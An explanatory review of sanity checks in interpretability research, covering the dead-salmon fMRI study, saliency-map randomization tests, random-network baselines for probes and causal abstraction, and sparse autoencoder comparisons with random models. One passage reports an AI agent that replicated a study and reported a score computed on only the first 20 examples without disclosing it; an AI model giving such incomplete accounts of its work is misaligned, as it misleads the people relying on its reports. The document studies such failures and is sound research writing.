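# Checks that exposed false progress in interpretability and alignment research

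## How a wrong result can look like progress

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Both fields have produced false progress, meaning apparent advances that later turned out to be nonexistent or much smaller than claimed. Researchers expose false progress with checks, which are tests whose outcomes would differ if the claimed result were false.

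In a well-known 2009 brain-imaging study, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon into an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for brain activity. They showed the fish 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Then they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, using a common statistical threshold. A cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller region in its spinal column registered as significantly active.

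The analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. Scanning software divides the image into small blocks called voxels, about 130,000 in a typical scan, and runs a separate statistical test on each. At the threshold the team used, noise passes the test about one time in a thousand, so a typical scan with no brain activity should still show about 130 active voxels. A correction makes the threshold stricter to account for the number of tests. One kind limits the chance of any false positive in the scan, and another limits the expected share of false positives among the reported voxels. The salmon's apparent activity disappeared under both, even when the team loosened the limit from 5% to 25%.

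Every major imaging package already included corrections for multiple comparisons, but between a quarter and two fifths of the fMRI studies in the five journals that Bennett and colleagues surveyed for 2008 had not used them. The share had fallen to about 10% by the time the dead salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, which says the study may have contributed to the drop. As Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Go Figure*, the study's message was to adjust for multiple comparisons, and after the adjustment the scan correctly showed nothing. People often misread the study as proof that fMRI does not work. When a result fails a check, the failure is evidence against the inference drawn from it, and only sometimes against the instrument.

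### Networks and the methods for studying them

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through many simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. The numbers that determine those steps are called weights. They start random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network produces the desired outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns, which is why interpretability exists. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from a particular input to its output, so they change with the input while the weights stay the same. A neuron is a single unit of the network, with one activation for each input (or, in a language model, for each piece of text in the input).

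Most of the disputed results come from a handful of methods.

A saliency map is a picture meant to show which parts of an input mattered most to the output. The usual method calculates, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. For a photograph that a network labels "cat", the map might highlight the ears.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. A researcher can use one to test whether a language model represents grammar. The researcher records the model's activations on many words, labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and trains the probe to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe does well on new words, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it.

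Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a problem that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address. An SAE is a separate network trained to rewrite the activations of the model being studied as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Standard training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the list of original activations, ĥ is the reconstruction, and z is the list of feature strengths. The first term penalizes bad reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths, so a larger λ pushes the SAE to use fewer features at a time. Researchers then name each feature based on the texts where it is most active.

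Steering means changing a model's activations to change its behavior. A researcher might average a language model's activations over requests it refuses, subtract the average over requests it answers, and add the difference to its activations while it runs. If the model then refuses harmless requests, the difference has some causal influence on refusal, but this alone does not explain how refusal works.

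A defense is a measure meant to stop attacks on a model. An attack might be a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice but makes a classifier mislabel it, or a prompt worded so that a language model gives help it should withhold.

### Evidence that would have looked the same

The uncorrected analysis would have found active voxels in the salmon whether or not the salmon was processing anyone's emotions. In most of the failures in interpretability and alignment, too, the evidence offered for a claim would have looked the same if the claim had been false. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a general account of evidence on this point. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) writes that a conjecture passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false.

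Software that searches for simpler descriptions of physical systems provides a clear example. A standard requirement for such a description is closure, which means that the simplified variables must predict their own future without using the original ones. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a description that maps every state of the system to zero. This description contains no information about the system, but it passed the closure test on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems because it correctly predicts that zero will be followed by zero. It failed on the other five only because of a numerical problem. More data would not have helped, since the prediction is correct for any data. A different test, which required the description to preserve measurable quantities chosen beforehand, rejected it on all 129 systems.

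*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) was an early statement of this problem in interpretability. It argued that the field relied too much on intuition, which had in some cases already caused "illusory progress". One of its two case studies was saliency maps. Earlier work had found that many saliency methods drew nearly the same map after researchers replaced all of a network's weights with random numbers or trained the network on shuffled labels. The maps also often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained network. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked right. Leavitt and Morcos wrote that the methods "provided the answer we wanted to hear", whether or not it was true. By then, researchers had already applied saliency maps to medical images.

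Their other case was a neuron that researchers had found in a text-predicting network. Its activity tracked sentiment, that is, whether a text was positive or negative. When another team switched the neuron off, the network's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed. It had been natural to conclude that the network used this neuron to judge sentiment, but the neuron's activity would have tracked sentiment whether or not the network depended on it.

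Leavitt and Morcos blamed hypotheses too vague to be falsified, persuasive pictures, methods whose basic assumptions were untested, too little quantitative evidence, and too few experiments on whether explanations help their intended users. They wanted researchers to keep using intuition, but only as a source of hypotheses. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that many explanations of network mechanisms still fall short of the standard Leavitt and Morcos set in 2020, although methods that intervene on a network do better. Barez and colleagues likewise report that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the results seem plausible.

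In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. A simple probe could still predict the sentences' sentiment from the activations with some accuracy, even though the network was untrained. They think the problem is more fundamental than it was in brain imaging, where one correction was enough. Many incompatible explanations can fit the same measurements of a large network, so finding one that fits is weak evidence that it is correct.

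### What every check asks

The checks use quite different methods, but each involves some version of three questions: what is the result compared with, which inputs does it cover, and what outcome would count against the claim?

A probe accuracy of 90% means little unless we know how the same probe scores on a random network, or how a word list scores without any network. Barez and colleagues recommend choosing baselines before applying the method, and suggest random directions, individual neurons and ordinary probes. The order matters because a researcher who already has a good-looking result can usually find a baseline that it beats.

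Inputs can mislead even when nobody has chosen them to make the result look good. Leavitt and Morcos retell an example about a neuron that responds most strongly to random static. A program that constructs the "ideal" input for this neuron may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which an AI agent repeated a study of how a language model predicts acronyms. The agent reported a score for its explanation without mentioning that the score came from only the first 20 examples.

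Leavitt and Morcos show how to make a claim falsifiable by rewriting one hypothesis several times. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function cannot be disproved, because nobody knows what it would mean for it to be false. "We should find feature-selective neurons" can be disproved, but finding a few shows very little. A better version predicts that switching such neurons off will lower accuracy. The strongest version predicts by how much and on which images (neurons selective for curves should matter most for pictures of round objects). It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on patterns spread over many neurons, in which case removing such a pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) fixes a numerical threshold before the analysis. A claim that misses the threshold has failed, and its author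 cannot quietly restate it in a weaker form.

### The order of the checks

A reviewer with a new result in hand would run six kinds of check, in roughly this order:

1. Random networks: run the same explanation method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing that needs explaining.
2. Control tasks: give a probe arbitrary labels that it can only memorize, and compare its accuracy there with its accuracy on the real labels.
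3. Simple baselines: do the same job in the cheapest way already available, and see whether the new method does it better.
4. Downstream tasks: use the method for something people want done for its own sake, and measure whether it helps.
5. Adaptive attacks: have someone who knows how a defense works try to defeat it.
6. Planted ground truth: put a feature, mechanism or behavior into a system on purpose, and see whether the method finds it.

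Not every check applies to every claim. For example, a control task can't test a defense, and an attack, in the sense meant here, can't test a saliency map. The order of the checks mostly follows how much effort they take. Randomizing weights or shuffling labels usually means running existing code a second time, whereas a serious attack takes skilled people, and planting a known answer may require training a new model. If a saliency map looks the same on a random network, there is little point in studying whether it helps doctors.

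Simple checks can refute a claim, but passing them establishes less. Méloux and colleagues, who formalize the comparison with random networks as a statistical test, call it a very low bar. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports an experiment on SAE features, which are usually named for the concept that turns up unusually often when the feature is active. This naming procedure correctly rejected all 16 meaningless features. But among the strongly matching features it accepted, removing the feature hurt the model's predictions specifically for the named concept only 45% of the time, compared with 0.5% for comparison features with similar activity. The names were therefore informative, but more than half lacked support from the removal test, which may have missed some real effects.

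### Rerunning a check and inventing one

All six checks are established, meaning that someone has published the procedure and others can rerun it on a new result. The correction missing from the salmon study was already established in 2009. Rerunning a check takes care, but someone has already worked out what to test. *The Story is Not the Science* shows how much of this work can be done without a person. Its automated evaluator caught the 20-example shortcut by following the study's stated instructions and computing the score on the full dataset.

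Other claims need a new falsification test because no established check covers them. Leavitt and Morcos devised one to find out whether image networks need the neurons, common in such networks, that respond mainly to one class of object. The established check was to switch these neurons off, and it gave mixed answers. It also could not settle the question, because the rest of the network had learned with those neurons in place. A network may perform worse after losing a part it never needed to develop. The new test depended on noticing this limit, since nothing in the established procedure leads to it. Leavitt and Morcos trained new networks with a penalty on this kind of selectivity. The networks managed largely without it, and some performed better.

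The salmon result came about in a similar way, but more by luck. According to Scientific American, the team was testing its scanner before a study of human subjects and had already scanned a pumpkin and a game hen. The salmon data then sat unused until one of the researchers wanted an example of bad analysis for a seminar.

How checking is divided between people and computers matters more once AI systems produce research faster than people can read it. Barez and colleagues note that human researchers already introduce new kinds of SAE faster than anyone replicates the old ones. Computers can rerun established checks on thousands of results, so checking of familiar kinds of claim can grow with the output. For an unfamiliar claim, a person or an AI system must first work out how the claim could be false despite the evidence, then find an experiment that would tell the difference. If only people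 can do that, their reading time limits how many new kinds of claim get a proper test, and the errors most likely to go undetected are those for which no check exists yet.

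## Running an explanation method on a network with random weights

Suppose a saliency map for a photograph of a bird outlines the bird. If the method produces the same outline for a copy of the network with random weights, the outline is not evidence that the trained network recognized the bird by its shape, or of anything else it learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a procedure, and theirs are the results that Leavitt and Morcos later used as a case study. They tested most of the popular methods of the time. The plainest is the gradient, the usual measure of how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Other methods modify the gradient to get cleaner pictures:

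- Gradient×input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that fade in from a baseline, usually a black image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline.
- Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backward through the layers but sets negative values to zero on the way.
- GradCAM uses the last layer that still has a spatial layout, where the image has shrunk to a coarse grid, and so marks whole regions. Guided GradCAM multiplies its map by the guided backpropagation map.

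### How the check works

Adebayo and colleagues randomized weights in three ways. Full randomization replaces all the weights at once. Cascading randomization replaces them layer by layer, from the output back toward the input, and produces a new saliency map after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Single-layer randomization changes one layer and leaves the rest trained, which shows which layers the map depends on.

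A second test randomizes the training data. The researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network could only memorize these labels, so it did no better than guessing on new images. If a method draws the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the map cannot explain anything about how images relate to their labels. The paper illustrates this with CT scans that have randomly assigned diagnoses.

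Both tests require a measure of how similar two maps are. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each pixel's value with its rank and compares the two sets of ranks. It is 1 if the maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two pictures by brightness, contrast and how their pixels vary together. To calibrate the measures, the team compared real maps of ImageNet photographs with pure noise, and every measure was within 0.005 of zero.

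A small example shows what the check can detect. The "image" is four pixels in a row with brightness 1, 3, 9 and 5, and the "network" multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. The trained weights are 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the random ones are 0.6, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2. One candidate saliency map scores each pixel by how much it differs from its left neighbor (counting the border as 0), which makes it a crude edge detector.

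| Map | Trained weights | Random weights | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, signs ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference from neighbor | 1, 2, 6, 4 | 1, 2, 6, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.5, −0.4, 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Gradient×input | 0.4, 1.8, 4.5, 1.5 | 0.6, 1.5, −3.6, 1.0 | −0.2 | 1 |

The edge map never uses the weights, so it is the same for any network, and the check rejects it. The gradient of this network is simply its list of weights, so it changes whenever they do. Its ranks are 2, 4, 3, 1 before randomization and 4, 3, 1, 2 after. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 10, and the formula 1 − 6 × 10 / (4 × (4² − 1)) gives 0. (Other random weights would give other values, which average out to 0.)

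Gradient×input is harder to judge. The signed values in the maps from the trained and random networks are nearly unrelated, but the brightest pixel dominates both maps, and ranking the pixels by absolute value gives the same order in each.

### Which methods failed

Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps did not change however much of the network the team randomized. In one test, the team used a model trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a model with entirely random weights. A doctor could not have used such a map to learn what the model relied on.

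The gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. Integrated gradients and gradient×input gave the mixed result in the table's last row. The outline of a bird was still visible in their explanations after the team randomized several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation stayed high when the team ignored signs. When they kept the signs, it dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

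Adebayo and colleagues explained why gradients can outline edges in an image even when the network's weights are random. They analyzed a simple network that slides one small filter across the image, keeps only the positive responses and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights applied to that pixel at positions where the response is positive. In a uniform area, the pattern of positive responses is the same around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge, the pattern changes, and so does the value. This happens for almost any filter, trained or not, so the edges come from the network's architecture. The team only conjectured that something similar happens in deep networks.

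### Disputes over the verdicts

Some of the disagreement is about whether to keep the signs of the attributions when comparing maps. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo's team had reported that integrated gradients barely responded to randomization. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the method's inventors, traced the result to how the team had compared the maps in a note on that paper. The images were handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, which are typically almost 80% black. Integrated gradients gives exactly zero to any pixel that matches the black baseline, so any two maps of the same digit agree on most pixels, regardless of the network. Leaving those pixels out lowered the correlation to about 0.4, and keeping the signs lowered it to 0. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* then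 reported the correlations both with and without signs.

Sundararajan and Taly's reply establishes that the method's numbers depend on the network's weights. They did not claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy. The objection to the pictures still stands, because people usually look at maps that show only how strongly each pixel is marked, and those maps looked much the same when the weights were random.

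Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, confirmed that the picture survives because the method multiplies by the input. Without that step, integrated gradients maps for images looked random once the researchers had randomized a few layers. On a text classifier, the maps changed a great deal with or without the multiplication. A language model represents each word by many numbers, and researchers add up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word, so much of the input's pattern cancels out. A method that fails the check on images may therefore pass it on text, so anyone who wants to use the method on text has to run the check on text.

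Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images can decide the outcome of this check even within image classification. A correct map for a network trained on MNIST should highlight the digit, but a random network's map may well highlight it too, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps then match even if the method works perfectly.

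They built tasks on which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, the network sees two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and has to name the object from a particular group (here the espresso). Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso on the trained network, but marked both photographs on a random network. Guided backpropagation also passed on a task in which the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. On these tasks, the check gave no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

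This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network, but it does not show that the bone X-ray maps are informative. If the trained and random networks produce the same maps for a set of images, those maps are no evidence of what training added, even if the method is sound and the match is due to the images. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation should depend on the model, but they worry that the check is too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

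Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, blurred the 30 image patches that each explanation map marked most strongly and measured how much the network's prediction worsened. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients on this test, but ranked below both in the randomization test. The researchers found two reasons for the conflict.

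The similarity measure favors noisy maps. Two unrelated maps of pure noise have an SSIM near zero, which counts as the best possible score. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so they score well partly for that reason.

The cascade also changes the network less than it seems to. When it has randomized only the top layers, the lower ones still respond strongly to the bird and weakly to the sky, and the random layers above them mostly pass that difference on. A theorem in the paper shows that if one group of activations is ten times as strong as another of the same size, there is at most about a 3% chance that random weights let the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. In one such network, randomizing a single layer left the scores for the 1,000 possible classes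 strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should therefore change little when randomization has little effect on the network.

The point about lower layers applies to the intermediate steps of the cascade and to single-layer randomization, but it cannot explain the X-ray maps, where every weight was random. Binder and colleagues do not dispute the basic requirement. They conclude that the check can show whether randomization affects a map, but that nobody should use it to rank the methods that pass.

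Two members of that team then helped to repair the check. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed one version that averages each map over about 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. Another version replaces the comparison with a measure of how much a map's entropy rises after full randomization. Entropy here is roughly how evenly the map's values spread over their range.

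Under the entropy version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods. The explanations from all ten methods changed somewhat, so every method passed the yes-or-no test, but all scored poorly in absolute terms. Hedström and colleagues also included a map of random numbers as a minimum baseline, and it sometimes ranked above GradCAM. This makes the ranking a weak basis for choosing a method, and they advise against relying on any single measure.

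### What a pass establishes

Passing this check shows that an explanation depends on the trained weights, but not that it is correct. A program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass perfectly, because new weights would produce entirely different noise.

Researchers still run this check routinely, and it is more informative alongside a test that random output would fail. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) presents a method that splits an image classifier's score into contributions from parts of the image and from pairs of parts. Randomizing the final stage of a bird classifier cut its accuracy from 92% to 1.5%, and the rank correlation between the contributions before and after was zero. Random contributions would also have shown no correlation. But the method's contributions reproduced the classifier's score to within 0.000015 on all 5,794 test images, which random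 ones could not do.

### A significance test against random networks

Adebayo and colleagues mostly judged by eye and by correlation whether a map had changed. Méloux and colleagues generalize the comparison to any method that yields a score for how well its explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy. The null hypothesis is that the explanation arises from random computation, meaning that a network with the same architecture and no learned mechanism would give a score as good. To test it, a researcher makes B randomized copies of the network, applies the whole method to each one, and calculates

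p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

A small p-value means that random networks rarely do as well.

The earlier result, in which a probe predicted sentiment from a BERT model with random weights, shows why guessing is the wrong comparison. Méloux and colleagues trained a probe on each layer of the trained BERT, using 1,000 film-review sentences, and every probe clearly beat guessing. But when they compared the layers with those of 20 randomized copies, none was significantly better. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were significantly better than the randomized copies, and by smaller margins than over guessing.

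The sentiment result does not show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. The gap between trained and random networks widened in the later layers, and 20 random copies are too few for a sensitive test. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the result misses the usual 5% threshold if even one copy matches the trained network. Correcting for testing twelve layers, the step missing from the salmon study, would require at least 239 copies under the simplest correction.

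The choice of what to randomize also matters. In a third experiment, the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. The team randomized the layers that process the text but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers the model first uses to represent each word. The embeddings alone predicted location better than chance. If the team had randomized them too, it would have credited the later layers with information already in the embeddings. The final layers still did significantly better under this stricter comparison. Shuffling the labels is another possible null model, closely related to the control tasks that researchers use for probes.

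Several incompatible explanations of what a network computes can all pass this very easy test, so Méloux and colleagues want researchers to compare an explanation with serious alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

As with SAEs, researchers have reported plausible results on random networks for some methods that intervene on a network, even though these methods test causes instead of correlations. The most extreme case involves causal abstraction, which tries to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm.

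The standard experiment swaps activations between inputs. For example, a sentence might introduce Anna and Ben and end with "Ben gave it to", where the right continuation is "Anna". A proposed algorithm might compute the order in which the names appear, store it in a variable, and use that variable to pick the answer. To test whether a language model does the same, a researcher runs it on two such sentences and copies the activations thought to hold the variable from one run into the other. The intervention succeeds if the model's answer matches what the algorithm would answer after the same swap. The share of interventions that succeed is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

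The variable doesn't have to correspond to particular neurons, so the researcher first trains an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, and then swaps some of those coordinates. Most work has used linear maps that only rotate or reflect the space of activations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, given a few assumptions. Two assumptions matter most. Different inputs must always produce different activations in every layer, so the activations identify the input completely. Every layer must have activations that lead to each possible output, so some setting of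 them produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. The network must also be large enough to lay out the algorithm's variables in order. A flexible enough map can then match inputs to the required answers like a lookup table, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting.

The theorem covers networks that solve the task, but the experiments also fitted the algorithm to networks that cannot solve it. With a flexible, non-linear map, Pythia language models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on the names task at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. A much smaller random network exceeded 80% on another task, which involved comparing pairs of inputs. If every random copy also scores 100%, the formula above gives p = 1, so a perfect score obtained this way is no evidence that training gave the network the algorithm.

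Restricting the map to linear functions helped. In the largest Pythia model, a linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they cannot justify the restriction formally. A linear map's accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy on the task, so linear maps may learn part of the task too. A linear map could also miss a real mechanism if the network stores the information non-linearly.

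Testing on unfamiliar names gave a clearer separation. The flexible maps did well on new sentences that used names from the training sentences, but their accuracy was low when all the names were new. A map that had found a real variable for the order of the names should have worked for any names.

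## Comparing trained sparse autoencoders with random ones

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, so, like a very flexible alignment map, it might fit the activations of even a network that has learned nothing. To check this, some researchers trained ordinary SAEs on a randomized language model, while others kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE.

### What an SAE should recover

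SAE research starts from the hypothesis that a language model represents each concept as its own direction in the space of activations. A list of activations h is then roughly a sum a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, where f₁ is the direction for one concept and a₁ is how strongly that concept is present. Only a few concepts are present in any particular piece of text, so almost all the strengths are zero. This sparsity lets the model represent more concepts than it has neurons.

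An SAE tries to work out this sum from the activations alone. Its encoder calculates feature strengths z from h, and its decoder rebuilds h by adding up its own directions d in those strengths:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The training loss, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, does not include the model's own directions f, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the SAE has found them. Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and are present with strengths 3 and 4, so the activations are (3, 4). An SAE with the single direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild these activations exactly with one feature of strength 5. The correct pair of directions also rebuilds them exactly, but its loss is higher because its strengths add up to 7.

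Researchers therefore look for further evidence, such as whether people or language models can describe what a feature responds to. Comparing trained SAEs with random ones tests whether accurate reconstructions and readable features show that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most were TopK SAEs, which replace the penalty on feature strengths with a rule that keeps only the k largest (here 32). The team compared the trained models with three randomized versions and a control:

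- One version replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that part of the model.
- Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings of the tokens (words or pieces of words).
- The third was the saved copy of the model from before training.
- The control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred, so the activations said nothing consistent about the text.

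The team sampled 100 features from each SAE. To score each feature, the team gave a language model passages on which the feature was active and had it write an explanation. The team then gave the model passages with certain tokens marked, and the model used the explanation to predict whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The randomized versions did relatively badly at the smallest model sizes, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and randomized models. The pattern held when the team varied the dictionary size and, for some models, when it trained the SAEs on ten times as much text.

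The features from trained and randomized models did differ in how many different tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a feature's activity across tokens, which is zero if the feature responds to only one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations.

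One feature from the middle of an untrained model responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. The feature only picked out a word, but the automatic explanation mentioned people who train others, units of measurement and abbreviations for technical standards, which sounds like a description of one or more concepts.

Random networks can produce such features because they don't destroy the structure of their input. Multiplying the sum a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … by a random matrix W gives a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂) + …, which has the same strengths on new directions. Words already occur sparsely in text, so an SAE can find sparse features for them after a random layer too. In small-scale experiments by Heap and colleagues, random layers sometimes made data look sparser. They leave open whether this effect or the preservation of existing sparsity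 matters more in language models.

An SAE on a random network may therefore describe that network correctly, just as a correct saliency map for a random network may highlight a digit. Treating a readable feature as evidence of something the model learned would be a mistake.

### Replies from SAE researchers

The online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* compared these results to the dead salmon. One participant agreed with Leo Gao, who had helped scale SAEs to GPT-4, that the problem was how people evaluate SAEs. Gao was willing to bet that features from random networks would be much worse than those from real language models.

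Another participant attributed the similar scores to the single-token features. A language model can easily describe a feature that responds to one word and predict when it will be active, so an SAE full of such features gets a high average score. The entropy results support this explanation. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* analyzed 3.5 million features from five models and found that single-token features in trained models are mostly confined to the start of the network. Finding many of them in later layers is therefore a reason for suspicion, even though they raise the average readability score.

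The same participant pointed out that Anthropic's first SAE paper, in 2023, had already included a model with random weights. The researchers examined the features directly and found many that responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". They could make little sense of the rest, and concluded that training had given their model richer structure than the text alone could explain.

Heap and colleagues do not dispute that conclusion. They say that SAEs may capture things in trained models that are absent from random ones, and that their finding concerns the average scores. The first version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The ICLR conference lists it as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which attributes the problem to the metrics.

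### Randomizing part of the SAE

A random language model shows how well an SAE can score without anything learned by the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked instead how much the SAE itself has to learn. They used activations from two trained language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

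- The Frozen Decoder has random directions d that never change. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder also starts from random directions but can adjust them slightly. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
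- The Frozen Encoder has random weights that largely fix which texts activate each feature. Only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

The team had noticed that, during training, SAEs reach most of their final accuracy while their directions are still close to where they started. The Soft-Frozen Decoder tests whether those small adjustments are enough to reach that accuracy.

The comparison used three common measures besides reconstruction. To measure interpretability, one language model described a feature and another used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate it. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurately a probe classifies texts from that feature alone. Causal editing replaces some of the feature strengths for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit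 makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

In the headline results, the restricted versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The restricted scores don't all come from the same version, since the probing score is the Frozen Decoder's and the editing score is the Soft-Frozen Decoder's. The gaps vary more in the fuller results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma. Explained variance, in the first column, is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average.

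| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Fully trained SAEs were usually better. The team made 30 comparisons on each measure, covering both language models and several ways of setting the random values. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for one-feature probing and 20 for causal editing. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 30. The word "match" in the paper's abstract is therefore too strong as a general description, although the gaps are often small.

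Interpretability and sparse probing use only the feature strengths, which come from the encoder. The Frozen Decoder has a trained encoder, so its good probing score doesn't show that random features are as good as learned ones. The Frozen Encoder is the better test, and it did worse, with a probing accuracy of 0.64 and only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 for interpretability. Guessing would give 0.5 on both measures, though, so a fair part of the usual score requires no learning about when a feature should be active. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. With 73,728 features, some will match a given concept by accident, just as some voxels in the salmon scan seemed active.

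The causal editing score is the average of how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the intended fact but would almost always leave the others alone. One Frozen Decoder on Llama came close to this case. It had an explained variance of 0 and probed at chance, but scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Compared with a score of 0.5 for doing nothing, the Frozen Decoder's 0.55 in the table is poor. Only the Soft-Frozen Decoder equaled full training on that layer.

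### How random the Soft-Frozen Decoder is

Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of any of the Soft-Frozen Decoder's 73,728 directions reaching a particular concept's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The chance is so small because Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a large space are almost always nearly perpendicular. The team concluded that the Soft-Frozen Decoder does well by combining nearly random directions efficiently, without finding meaningful ones.

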